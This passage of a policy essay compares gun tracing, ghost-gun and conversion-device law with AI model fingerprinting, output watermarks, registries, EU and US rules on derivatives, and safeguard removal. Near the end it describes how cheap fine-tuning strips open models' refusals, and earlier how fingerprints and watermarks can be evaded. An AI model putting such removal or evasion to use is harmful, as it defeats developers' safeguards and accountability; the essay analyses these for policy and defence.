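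The median time-to-crime was 4.2 years in 2017, 2.1 years in 2021 and 2.9 years in 2023. In 2023, police recovered 20 percent of the traced guns within a year of sale. A year's sales make up about 4 percent of the guns in private hands, so new guns are about five times as common among traced guns as among privately held ones. Traces of older guns probably fail more often, which exaggerates the difference. But even if every gun that ATF failed to trace were old, new guns would still make up 16 percent of all the guns it tried to trace, four times their share of guns in private hands.

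The person found with a traced gun is usually not the one who bought it. For guns traced in 2022 and 2023, the buyer and the possessor were different people in 56 percent of cases and the same person in 13 percent. In the rest, police had no known possessor. Among cases with a known possessor, 81 percent involved someone other than the buyer. Those guns may have changed hands through trafficking, theft, a gift or an ordinary private sale.

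Changes in time-to-crime are harder to interpret than its level. Gun sales surged during the pandemic, so police would have recovered more new guns in 2021 even if straw purchases had not become more common. As sales fell, the share of guns recovered within a year of sale dropped from 32 percent to 20 percent in two years, back to its 2019 level. A fall in trafficking could also cause such a drop, and the national figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

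### Solving cases, finding traffickers and deterring them

A trace is most useful to detectives when a killer leaves the gun behind. In July 2022, a gunman killed seven people at an Independence Day parade in Highland Park, Illinois, and abandoned his weapon. The trace led investigators to Robert Crimo III, whose name was new to them, and they arrested him within hours. ATF says roughly 75 percent of trace requests produce a lead. That is close to the share that identify a buyer, so the agency may be counting nearly every named buyer as a lead. The figure doesn't show how many leads end in an arrest, and identifying the buyer is usually only the start of an investigation.

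Traces are more informative in combination. A single gun recovered after four months proves little, but ten such guns from one buyer suggest that the buyer is in the business of reselling them. Traces also identified the few dealers behind most crime guns and provided the evidence that Missouri's repeal had made new guns easier for criminals to get. In Boston in the 1990s, police and federal agents used traces to pursue people who supplied new handguns to gangs. Anthony Braga and Glenn Pierce evaluated the effort in 2005 and found a significant fall in the share of recovered handguns that were new. Youth shooting deaths also fell, but police were directly threatening gangs with arrests at the same time, so the trace work may have contributed little to that decline.

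Evidence for deterrence is thinnest. Straw purchasers risk being traced through a gun's serial number, but they can claim that the gun was stolen or that they sold it in good faith, and prosecutors must prove otherwise. The evidence that publicity deters dealers is better. From 2003, Congress restricted the release of trace data through budget provisions known as the Tiahrt amendments. Webster and colleagues found in 2012 that, after the restrictions, the flow of new guns to criminals from Badger Guns, the Milwaukee shop that had changed its practices after bad publicity, rose by 203 percent. This is one shop, and other things changed there too, but the timing is what one would expect if the threat of exposure had been restraining it.

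All of this depends on which guns police choose to trace. Some forces trace every gun, while others trace only those from serious cases. ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* warns that police don't trace all crime guns and that some traced guns had no part in a crime. An increase in traces may therefore mean more gun crime or just more diligent police. Success rates also vary by state, from 85 percent in Wisconsin to 60 percent in Hawaii, so a map of where crime guns come from is more complete for some states than others. The data work best for comparing dealers or years within a city that traces consistently, and worst for estimating how many crimes any type of gun causes.

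### Marks on fired cartridges

Police often find spent cartridge cases at a shooting but no gun. They can photograph the scratches on a case and search for similar ones in a national database, which produced 193,269 leads in fiscal year 2025. A match links two shootings to the same gun but doesn't show who bought it. With microstamping, the maker engraves tiny characters on the firing pin, which stamps them on each case as the gun fires. The characters are meant to let police identify the gun from the case and then trace it to its buyer in the usual way.

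California passed the first microstamping law in 2007 and began enforcing it in 2013. Makers said the technology was impractical, and almost no new semi-automatic pistols reached the state's list of approved handguns. A federal judge blocked the requirement in March 2023. CRPA's *New Handguns Added to California Roster Pursuant to Boland v. Bonta* (2026), a notice from the gun-rights group that brought the case, reports that the block remains in force during the state's appeal and that California added 25 more models to the list on 3 September.

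The legislature replaced the law in 2023. Starting in January 2028, the new law allows dealers to sell newly made or newly delivered semi-automatic pistols only if the pistols can microstamp. The California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* explains that this requirement depends on two findings. The department made the first in July 2025, when it declared the technology viable. By July 2027 it must decide whether the parts or pistols are available to buy. It also had until July 2026 to fund or contract with a licensed maker of the parts. Because the department announced no contract, Edwards (2026) suspects in *California Microstamping Deadline Quietly Passes. What Happens Next?* that it missed this deadline, but the department hasn't confirmed this.

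Nobody can yet show how many shootings microstamping would help solve, because pistols that have it aren't on the market. Its effect would be gradual at best, since older guns would lack it, and owners could replace or damage the firing pin.

### Fingerprints placed in a model's weights

Putting a unique serial number on each copy of a model is harder than putting one on a gun, because all copies of a published file are identical. A developer can instead fingerprint the model, usually by training it to give an odd, fixed answer to a few secret prompts. If someone later offers a suspiciously similar model under another name, the developer can send it those prompts and check for the same answers.

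A fingerprint can still work after part of it is lost. Suppose the developer uses ten prompts and an unrelated model has a 1 percent chance of giving the right answer to each. The chance that an unrelated model matches at least five is about one in 40 million, so the developer can still identify a derivative that has lost half its secret answers.

Researchers test survival by altering marked models in the ways that ordinary users do:

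- *CTCC* (2025) hides its signal in the relation between several turns of a conversation. The researchers fine-tuned marked models on sets of 6,000, 15,000 and 52,000 examples, and separately pruned them, which means removing some of the weights, by 10 and 20 percent. Their fingerprint held up better than rival ones when they merged models, while a competing method called ProFlingo coped with merging and fine-tuning but did badly after pruning.
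- *EverTracer* (2025) looks for traces of text that the model has memorised. It remained detectable after merging, which can erase other fingerprints, and the tests also covered pruning of 5 to 20 percent.
- *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) creates the marked weights directly from a written instruction. Most models kept the fingerprint almost perfectly after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations, and it also survived quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits.

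Newer tests cover heavier alterations. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) prunes models by up to 50 percent. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) merges marked models with unmarked ones in nine proportions, from 10 to 90 percent marked. The range matters because a method that passes at 90 percent could fail at 10.

Fingerprints survive ordinary alteration more easily than deliberate removal. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery et al., 2025) describes how an operator who expects the check could get past ten recent fingerprinting schemes while leaving the models useful. Fingerprints are therefore good at catching a careless company that has renamed someone else's model, but a court or regulator shouldn't treat a missing fingerprint as proof that a model is original.

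### Tests of ancestry

An ancestry test needs no preparation by the developer. It compares the weights, internal activity or answers of two models to see whether they are more alike than unrelated models would be. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) proposes a test that follows how a model processes its input from layer to layer. In every case, the test gave an original model and its fine-tuned version a similarity score close to 1, the maximum. Two tests that compare the weights directly gave some of these pairs clearly lower scores.

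Tests that use only a model's answers are less certain but don't require access to the file. Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena tried one on more than 600 models in 2025. It found 80 to 90 percent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were derivatives. That would be accurate enough to help a host decide which uploads to inspect, but not to remove uploads automatically, since at least one in 20 flagged models would not be a derivative.

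A model's ancestry can also come to light by accident. In 2024, developers of a Chinese model called MiniCPM noticed that Llama3-V, released by a student team at Stanford, could read ancient characters from bamboo strips. The MiniCPM developers had labelled images of these characters themselves and never published them. The students apologised and withdrew their model. The evidence was less clear in a dispute the next year, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied copying, and critics questioned whether the measure could distinguish copying from similar design. Gun examiners don't have this problem with serial numbers, because they only need to check whether two numbers match.

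### Watermarks in what a model writes

A watermark in a model's output is the closest counterpart to microstamping, since it marks what the tool leaves behind. In the method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two groups before each word, and the software nudges the model towards one of them. If the groups are equal in size, a person who doesn't know the rule will choose about half their words from the favoured group, or about 100 in a 200-word text, give or take 7. A text with 140 is almost certainly watermarked, because a count that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 million texts.

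This watermark works for a closed model, where the developer runs the software that selects the words. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model runs that software and can leave the watermark out, much as a gun owner could swap the engraved pin. Researchers have tried to train the watermark into the weights instead. Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues tested the existing methods in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) and found that none was durable against common changes such as fine-tuning, merging and quantization.

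### Registering models

A register could at least record which models exist and who made them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments require developers to report advanced models before making them available. An entry would include the model's size, training data, computing power and test results, and whether its weights are open. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before using it, and developers who failed to register would face fines based on their turnover.

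This resembles the gun maker's records more than a register of gun owners, so it avoids most of the privacy objections. It handles derivatives poorly, because there are too many to register one by one, and someone who has stripped a model's safeguards won't report it. McKernon and colleagues propose letting developers group related models into families. A host could extend that idea by testing the ancestry of unlabelled uploads and assigning each to its registered parent.

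### No record of the buyer

Even a perfect fingerprint would lead an investigator only from a model to its developer, as a serial number leads to a gun's maker. The trace would then fail because there is no chain of sales to follow. People can download most models from Hugging Face without logging in, and they can then pass on copies that no host has a record of. Even a complete list of downloaders would hardly narrow the search if a million people had downloaded the file.

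To check a model's fingerprint, investigators also need its weights or at least its answers, but a criminal who runs the model at home exposes neither. After an AI-assisted break-in, the victim may have only server logs and a malicious program. By the time police seize the computer that holds the model, they usually already have a suspect.

Fingerprints could still reveal patterns across cases, as combined traces do for guns. If investigators recovered models from 50 fraud cases and found that 40 descended from the same release, its developer would know which safeguards had failed, and hosts would know which derivatives to check first. Regulators would also get some of the evidence on marginal risk that they now lack. Like gun traces, the sample would be biased because it would include only criminals who got caught. Publishing the results might also make developers more careful, as exposure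 seems to have done with gun dealers, though nobody has tried this with AI models.

### A separate mark for each recipient

A developer could try to restore the buyer's record by giving each recipient a slightly different copy of the model. There would be enough distinct marks, since twenty yes-or-no features can distinguish about a million recipients. In another 2025 study, Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 separate fingerprints into a model with 8 billion weights without making it noticeably worse. A developer would want many more features than the minimum, because recipients who compared their copies could find and alter the differences.

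Copying is the bigger obstacle. Suppose 1,000 people receive individually marked copies, one of them leaks the file, and 100,000 strangers download it. Every downloaded copy carries the leaker's mark, so if a stranger uses the model in an attack, the trace leads to the leaker, who may never have met the attacker and may have been hacked. Traces of 100,000 guns would lead to thousands of different sales and show which buyers and dealers kept reappearing, whereas traces of these copies would all lead to the same person.

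Marking each copy of a model individually is useful when a developer shares it with a small group before release. Mistral had marked the copy that leaked under the name Miqu, and a tester who knows about such a mark has a reason to guard the file. In a public release, the marks would lead to throwaway email addresses unless the developer verified the identity of everyone who downloads the model. If the licence allows redistribution, as most open-weight licences do, the first person to repost the file has done nothing wrong.

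## Ghost guns and privately altered models

Tracing works only if a gun has a serial number, and since 2017 US police have recovered growing numbers of guns that never had one. Many were built from kits. Companies sold the kits without background checks because the law regulated one part of a gun, and the kits contained an unfinished version of that part. In 2022 the federal government applied the rules for guns to kits that a buyer can easily finish, and police have since found far fewer guns of the best-known brand. Altered AI models raise a similar question about when one product becomes another and who is responsible for it. The European Union decides this mainly by how much computing power the alteration took, which is a poor measure of how dangerous the altered model is.

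### One regulated part

A gun consists of dozens of parts, and requiring a licence for each would be unworkable. The Gun Control Act of 1968 therefore treats one part, the frame of a pistol or the receiver of a rifle, as if it were the whole gun. The frame or receiver is the main structural piece that holds the firing mechanism. A licensed maker must put a serial number on it, and a dealer who sells one on its own must run a background check on the buyer. Federal law does not regulate most of the other parts.

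Sellers could therefore avoid the law by selling frames that were not quite finished. For decades ATF did not treat a piece of metal or plastic as a frame until it reached a certain stage of manufacture. Companies sold pieces just below that stage, often called "80 percent" frames or receivers, and some packed them with the remaining parts and tools. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that these companies could sell to the public without background checks or serial numbers. The buyer usually broke no law either, because people may make guns for their own use without marking them. The main exception was a buyer whom the law bars from having a gun, but kit sellers had no duty to check whether a buyer was barred.

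In 1968 this gap hardly mattered, because few people could afford the equipment to make a reliable gun. Cheaper tools, stronger plastics and online sales changed that.

### What the counts include

Police send ATF details of the homemade guns they recover, although ATF can rarely trace one to a buyer. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* gives the yearly totals. These totals include conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically, because federal law treats each device as a machine gun in itself. The last column excludes these devices.

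| Year | Suspected ghost guns reported | Conversion devices among them | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | Not given | |
| 2018 | 2,648 | Not given | |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

The total hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, but only because the number of conversion devices doubled. The number of all other items fell by 11 percent, though this figure is approximate because another table in the same ATF document implies fewer conversion devices for those two years.

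Part of the earlier rise came from better reporting. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and ATF has spent years teaching them to recognise and report homemade guns. ATF thinks the true number is much higher, because officers have little reason to request a trace they know will fail. The agency's counts also differ. Its website gives 45,240 recoveries for 2016 to 2021, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), while the newer document gives 37,980 for 2017 to 2021. For both to be right, 2016 would need more than 7,000 recoveries, over four times as many as 2017, so ATF must have changed how it counts.

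State figures are even easier to misread. North Dakota reported 17 ghost guns in the five years to 2021 and 998 in the next two years, but at least 963 of the 998 were conversion devices.

Weingarten (2025), in *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces*, calculated for a gun-rights group that ghost guns made up 5.4 percent of the guns ATF traced in 2023. That implies about 510,000 traces, or roughly one for every 800 guns in private hands. If Americans own about 5 million homemade guns without serial numbers, as the Harvard estimate suggests, then police recovered about one in 230 of them in 2023, not counting conversion devices. That would make ghost guns three to four times as likely as other guns to reach the police. But new factory-made guns are overrepresented among traced guns by at least as much, and most ghost guns are fairly new, so the difference may be due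 more to their age than to the missing serial numbers.

Most recoveries do not follow a shooting either. ATF linked about 5,800, or 6 percent, of the 92,702 ghost guns recovered from 2017 to 2023 to homicides, attempted homicides and other violent crimes. *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story* (Asher, 2026) gives a figure of nearly 10 percent for traced guns of all kinds, though the two counts may define violent crime differently. Police recorded most of the other ghost guns as illegal possession, other weapon offences or still under investigation.

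There is better evidence that ghost guns help people avoid the check at a gun shop. A licensed dealer may not sell a handgun to anyone under 21. Among ghost gun possessors whose age police knew, the share under 25 rose from 33 percent in 2017 to 2021 to 39 percent in 2022 to 2023, and the share under 18 rose from 3.8 to 6 percent.

### The "readily converted" test

The Gun Control Act already covered any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. In 2022 ATF adopted a rule that applied those words to kits and extended the definition of a frame or receiver to unfinished ones that a person could readily complete. From that August, anyone in the business of selling these products needed a federal licence and had to mark them, keep records and run background checks on buyers.

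Under the rule, a conversion counts as "readily" done if it is fairly quick, easy and efficient, even if a faster way exists. ATF considers eight factors, including the time the work takes, the skill and equipment it needs, its cost and how easily the person can get any missing parts. A seller that asks ATF to classify a product in advance must also submit any templates, tools, instructions and marketing it supplies to buyers. The same piece of plastic might therefore be regulated as a frame only when it is sold with a template and instructions. Raw materials and unshaped blocks are exempt.

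The rule also cancelled ATF's earlier decisions that particular unfinished frames were not firearms. It does not stop people from making guns for themselves, but it requires a licensed dealer who acquires an unmarked homemade gun to put a serial number on it within seven days, or before selling it if that is sooner.

### *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

Kit makers and home gunsmiths sued before the rule took effect, arguing that the 1968 Act could not cover kits or unfinished frames at all. A district judge and an appeals court agreed. In March 2025 the Supreme Court reversed those decisions by seven votes to two.

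In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), Justice Neil Gorsuch based the U.S. Supreme Court majority's reasoning on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained everything needed for a semi-automatic pistol. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit before built a gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and public videos.

The Act requires that an object be a weapon and that it fire, be designed to fire or be readily convertible to do so. Gorsuch argued that "weapon" names something made for a purpose, and that speakers often use such words for unfinished objects when the purpose is clear, as when an author asks a friend's opinion of her unfinished novel. The Act also lists starter guns, which fire only blanks, among convertible weapons. Completing the kit took no more time, skill or special equipment than converting a starter gun, so the kit met the second requirement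 too.

The argument about frames was similar. Another part of the Act requires serial numbers on certain incomplete items that it calls frames or receivers. ATF had also regulated some unfinished frames for decades, and the challengers said they did not object to that.

The decision was narrow because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole. They argued that no kit could count as a firearm, so one kit that clearly did was enough to defeat their challenge. Gorsuch accepted that some kits need so much further work that the Act may not cover them, and left those for later cases.

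Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, pointed out that Congress mentioned conversion when it defined a weapon but not when it listed frames and receivers, which suggests that only finished ones count. He also thought that a box of parts was not yet a weapon, and that courts should read an unclear criminal law in favour of the people it might punish.

The case settled whether ATF had the authority to make the rule, but not whether the rule was constitutional. The challengers took that question back to the same district judge, Reed O'Connor, who ruled for them on 17 August 2026. He held that the rule violates the Second Amendment because making guns at home was common in early America. The government had cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder, but O'Connor said those laws were for preventing accidents, not for tracing guns or screening buyers. He also found the eight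 factors too vague, because the rule does not define when a piece of plastic becomes a firearm and people cannot know in advance whether theirs counts as one.

The order protects only the manufacturer Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, and it covers only some of the company's products, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). It leaves the rule in force for everyone else. The vagueness objection is the more important one for AI, because it would also apply to any test of how easily someone could alter a model.

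### After the rules and the lawsuits

Los Angeles had meanwhile sued Polymer80, which agreed in 2023 to pay $5 million and stop selling gun kits without serial numbers in California. Baltimore also settled with the company in 2024. By the end of that year, at least 17 states and Washington, DC had passed laws on homemade guns.

Police recovered 43 percent fewer Polymer80 guns in 2024 than in 2022, according to Everytown, which attributes the drop to the lawsuits and regulations. In New York City, police had seized 304 ghost guns by 10 August 2024, 168 by the same date in 2025, and 199 in 2026. Kriegstein (2026), in *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*, reports that the police department attributes the decline partly to lawsuits and to laws of 2022 and 2025 that restrict shipments into the city. But officers are finding more 3D-printed guns, so some makers may have switched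 to printing, which needs no kit.

Licensed companies also made 36 percent fewer "miscellaneous firearms" in 2023 than in 2022, according to the Justice Department. Most products in this ATF category are frames and receivers sold before anyone assembles them into a gun. The drop is weak evidence of the rule's effect, because gun production in general was falling after the pandemic boom.

All these figures compare the same place or product before and after the rules, so they can't separate the rules' effect from the general fall in violence and gun recoveries. The federal rule took effect everywhere at once, so there are no unaffected states to compare. The state laws offer a better test in principle, but researchers would first have to clean the data. Conversion devices account for less than 1 percent of California's reported ghost guns since 2017 and nearly half of Florida's, so comparing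 raw totals would mostly measure that difference. Researchers would also need to look at shootings as well as recoveries, because a fall in ghost guns would do little good if the same people bought stolen pistols instead.

Even so, the restrictions probably reduced the supply of kits. The number of one company's guns fell sharply after it lost its main way of selling them, which is hard to explain otherwise. Homemade guns other than conversion devices also declined nationally in the rule's first full year.

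### When an altered model counts as new

Altering an open-weight model is easier than finishing a gun kit, and far more people do it. Alibaba claims that its Qwen family has more than 200,000 derivatives across different platforms. Most are harmless, such as versions that write better Korean or fit on a phone. Testing each one for a single working day would take about 900 person-years, and developers keep releasing more.

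The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", usually the company that developed the model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission will generally presume such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

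A modifier often doesn't know the original figure. The threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model, according to the law firm Freshfields. Someone who crosses the threshold is responsible only for the modification and must, for example, document what they changed and which new data they used.

The threshold applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. When the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the result is legally the same model, no matter how much computing power the developer uses, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary. Otherwise a developer would have to redo the paperwork for every update.

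The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold for treating someone who modifies a model as a provider. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the Commission expects few current modifications to qualify. This protects hospitals, universities and small companies from a provider's duties, just as Congress never imposed comparable duties on gun owners who change a grip or a sight. But it also means that for nearly all derivatives, nobody has a provider's duties for the changes.

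### A fine-tune that costs about two dollars

Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, on roughly 36 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, that took 6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion, or 1.7 × 10²⁴, operations. A third of that is 5.8 × 10²³ operations.

Suppose someone fine-tunes the model on 10,000 example conversations of 500 tokens each, going through the set three times. That makes 15 million tokens, so fine-tuning takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 million, or 7.2 × 10¹⁷, operations. A rented data-centre chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in half an hour and cost about two dollars at most.

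The threshold is 800,000 times the compute used for the fine-tune. To reach it, this person would have to train the model on 12 trillion tokens, a third as many as it was originally trained on. Even the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 46,000 times the fine-tune's compute. That is nearly half the compute needed to train the guidelines' smallest reference model from scratch, based on figures in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

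Training a model on the 10,000 conversations takes the same computing power whether they show a helpful assistant for a furniture shop or a model answering requests for malicious software. The first set produces a furniture-shop assistant, while the second may produce a model that no longer refuses such requests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that far fewer examples can have this effect. Merging two models by averaging their weights would register even less computing power, since it involves no training.

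Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this. The Commission's draft had proposed about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. That is about 4,000 times what this fine-tune used. Any threshold low enough to cover the fine-tune would also cover the furniture shop.

The Commission could in principle rely on the basic test instead, because a cheap alteration can still change a model's systemic risk significantly. But it would first have to learn about the alteration, and small modifiers who read the FAQ would have good reason to think the duties don't apply to them.

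### Derivatives in US state laws

California's SB 53 similarly leaves out derivatives. Later fine-tuning counts toward the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, along with the original training. But a person becomes a "frontier developer", with duties under the law, only by using that much computing power themselves, so somebody who alters a huge model on a rented machine has no such duties.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, took the opposite approach and would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor its derivatives caused catastrophic harm. Responsibility for a derivative would have passed to whoever fine-tuned the model only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million doing so. Supporters of open models objected that no developer could foresee everything strangers might do with published weights. Governor Gavin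 Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing mainly that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

Other legislatures have tried definitions that don't depend only on computing power. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, as first passed, treated people as developers if they deliberately changed a system in a way that created a new and foreseeable risk of discrimination. Because that definition depends on what changed, it is more sensible than a compute threshold but much harder to apply to 200,000 models.

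### Regulating the model people start from

The gun rule and the EU guidance treat easy changes in opposite ways. The gun rule covers a kit that a buyer can turn into a gun in 21 minutes because the conversion is so quick. Under the EU guidance, if a user makes a model dangerous in half an hour, the result stays below the threshold because the change took so little time, and the ease of the change does not by itself add to the original developer's duties.

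Under a "readily converted" test for models, a developer would have to show, before publishing the weights, what a person with modest means could turn the model into. Testers would try to alter the model, and if they produced something that could, for example, carry out a cyberattack above a set limit, the developer would have to treat the original as if it already had that ability. This is more practical than tracking down altered versions, because there are only a few dozen leading developers.

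Such a test could meet Judge O'Connor's objection by setting a fixed budget, since a company can't predict how a regulator will apply eight factors without weights or limits. A regulator could give two experienced engineers a week and $10,000 of computing time, and publish both the budget and the results that would count as a failure. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but developers could run the same test before they applied. Regulators could also adopt ATF's practice of considering everything the seller supplies, because a model is easier to alter when it comes with detailed training instructions and ready-made fine-tuning software.

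Gorsuch's reasoning about purpose doesn't apply to open-weight models, though. An unfinished pistol frame has hardly any use except to become a pistol, but a general model can become a tutor, a translator or a hacking tool, and nobody can tell from the file which one its developer intended. A test that covered every model that can be converted into something harmful would cover every capable open-weight model, so the test has to depend on how dangerous the altered version is and on the marginal risk of releasing the original.

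The original developer also shouldn't be responsible for every change to its model. If a laboratory spends millions training an open model on its own virus data, the new ability comes mostly from the laboratory. A threshold for cost or computing power is useful here because it separates a conversion anybody could make from one that took serious resources. SB 1047 used its threshold to move responsibility from the original developer to whoever modified the model, whereas under the EU's rules, responsibility for a change below the threshold mostly disappears.

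That leaves the people who alter models and pass them on. Gun law lets people make guns for themselves but requires a licence to make them as a business. This distinction fits how the harm spreads. Among 299 ATF trafficking investigations that involved homemade guns and had a known channel, 64 percent included someone dealing without a licence. A similar rule for models would leave private experiments alone and put duties on anyone who offers a dangerous derivative to the public, including hosts. A host could treat an upload as a dealer treats a homemade gun, by recording which model it came from and testing it before offering it to others, at least when the parent model failed or nearly failed the test.

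Reclassifying a product under a precursor rule works less well for models than for kits. When ATF cancelled its old decisions in 2022, sellers had to change the kits they sold from then on, and each kit already sold could make only one gun. Methods of altering models improve, so a model that resists two engineers for a week in 2026 may take only an afternoon to alter in 2028. The regulator could then reclassify it, but everyone who wanted the file would already have it. The test therefore needs a margin for better methods, and a model that only just passes should be treated as failing.

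## Converted guns and models stripped of safeguards

A converted gun starts as a finished product that anyone eligible may buy, unlike a ghost gun, which starts as parts that the law once didn't cover. A small, cheap device turns an ordinary pistol into a legally restricted weapon that fires like a machine gun. Similarly, a little extra training makes an open-weight model answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Both alterations are hard to police because people make them quickly and in private. California has therefore begun to regulate pistol design, and AI researchers are trying to build models that are less dangerous once altered.

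### Conversion devices

A conversion device, often called a "switch", is small and easy to hide. Because it legally counts as a machine gun, having an unregistered one is a serious crime even for someone who has no pistol. People buy them anyway, and they sell online for about $25, according to the Brady Campaign, a gun-control group quoted in the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *Firearms* (2025).

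Police recovered 784 percent more of these devices in 2023 than in 2019, according to ATF. The Smoking Gun's *New ATF Data Shows Surge in Ghost Guns, Switches and Silencers* gives a total of 11,088 for the five years. More than half were recovered in 2023. The size of the increase depends heavily on the starting year, and it would be nearly fortyfold if counted from 2020, when police reported unusually few devices.

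Some of the rise may come from better records, because ATF added a category for the devices in 2023, as CBS News reported. But the number had already nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022. In September 2024 the Justice Department set up a task force on the devices.

Conversion devices still accounted for only about 1 percent of ATF's traces in 2023, but each one is a concern because automatic fire is hard to aim, which puts bystanders at greater risk. In 2022, a gun battle in Sacramento that involved a converted pistol killed six people and wounded twelve, and police found more than 110 cartridge cases there. These figures don't show how many of the victims would have escaped injury if the pistol had not been converted.

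### California's AB 1127

California had already banned the devices. AB 1127, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, regulates the pistols that accept them. Since 1 July 2026, dealers have not been allowed to sell a semi-automatic pistol of a certain design if a person can readily convert it by hand or with common household tools. The bill that the committee reviewed set these penalties for dealers:

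- First violation: a fine of up to $1,000.
- Second violation: a fine of up to $5,000 and possible suspension or loss of the dealer's licence.
- Third violation: a misdemeanour charge and loss of the licence.

People who already own such pistols may keep them. The bill also exempted sales to police, private sales that go through a dealer, and pistols that dealers had received before a cut-off date. The committee's staff warned that dealers and buyers might stock up before the deadline.

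In practice, the law nearly bans new sales of one brand, Glock. The staff counted 54 Glock pistols on California's list of approved handguns. The bill would take all of them off the market, and the staff asked whether this was a sufficiently tailored response to criminal misuse.

Gun Owners of California objected that nearly any semi-automatic pistol could in theory count as convertible. The definition avoids much of this problem because it covers only one type of internal design, and the bill's author argued that most handguns don't have it. Under the definition, one minor design change is not enough to take a pistol out of the category.

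The group had a stronger point about California's rules. Newer Glocks designed to reject the devices could not get onto the approved list, which requires safety features that older listed models don't need. The California Legislature's *AB 1127* has a separate provision for listed pistols that a maker changes only to remove the convertible feature. Without that provision, the state would have required a safer design while making it very hard to sell.

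AB 1127 also affects who can be sued. California already requires gun companies to have "reasonable controls" against misuse of their products and allows lawsuits against those that don't. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Firearms* (2025), the bill extends this requirement to include controls that prevent people from installing and using conversion devices.

Soon after Newsom signed California's law, Glock announced that it would discontinue many of its pistols and introduce a new "V" series. *Glock Retools* (2025), an article in the NRA magazine *America's 1st Freedom*, discusses the law's requirements. Glock was also under pressure from lawsuits that Chicago and several states had filed over conversions. A redesign can reach buyers in every state, including those without a law like California's.

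New York, Connecticut and Maryland have since passed similar laws. So far, courts have reached different results:

- In California, three gun-rights groups sued and then dropped their case, according to Office of Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel's *Landmark Legislation Closing DIY Machine Gun Loophole Goes Into Effect* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) sued on the day the law took effect, arguing that the state cannot ban the most popular type of handgun in America. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State Of California* (2026) records that a judge refused to suspend the law on 9 July and scheduled a hearing on a longer-lasting order for 8 September. The July ruling let the state enforce the law while the case proceeds, as CalMatters reported.
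- In Connecticut, a judge temporarily blocked the ban on 30 September, as Dwyer (2026), in *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*, reported. Glock and the gun industry's trade association had brought the case. According to Hutchison (2026), in *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*, the judge saw no adequate explanation for treating a pistol made that day as safe and an identical one made a day later as dangerous.
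- In Maryland, a court left the law in effect, according to CBS News' *Maryland's attorney general praises court ruling keeping state's "Glock ban" in effect*.

It is too early to know whether AB 1127 has reduced shootings. It took effect only in July 2026 and does nothing about the convertible pistols that Californians already own.

### How easily a model loses its safeguards

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned the relevant knowledge. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of the knowledge in place, so further training can undo the refusals without teaching the model anything new. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that builds open models, describes safeguards borrowed from closed models as trivial to bypass through fine-tuning, "even accidentally". For example, a furniture shop may weaken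 a model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model on its product catalogue.

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers reported that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, would fulfil 13 percent of harmful requests before a very small amount of extra training and 93 percent afterward. The half-hour fine-tune of an 8-billion-weight model described earlier would cost about two dollars, less than a tenth of the reported price of a pistol switch. Fine-tuning a much larger model would cost more.

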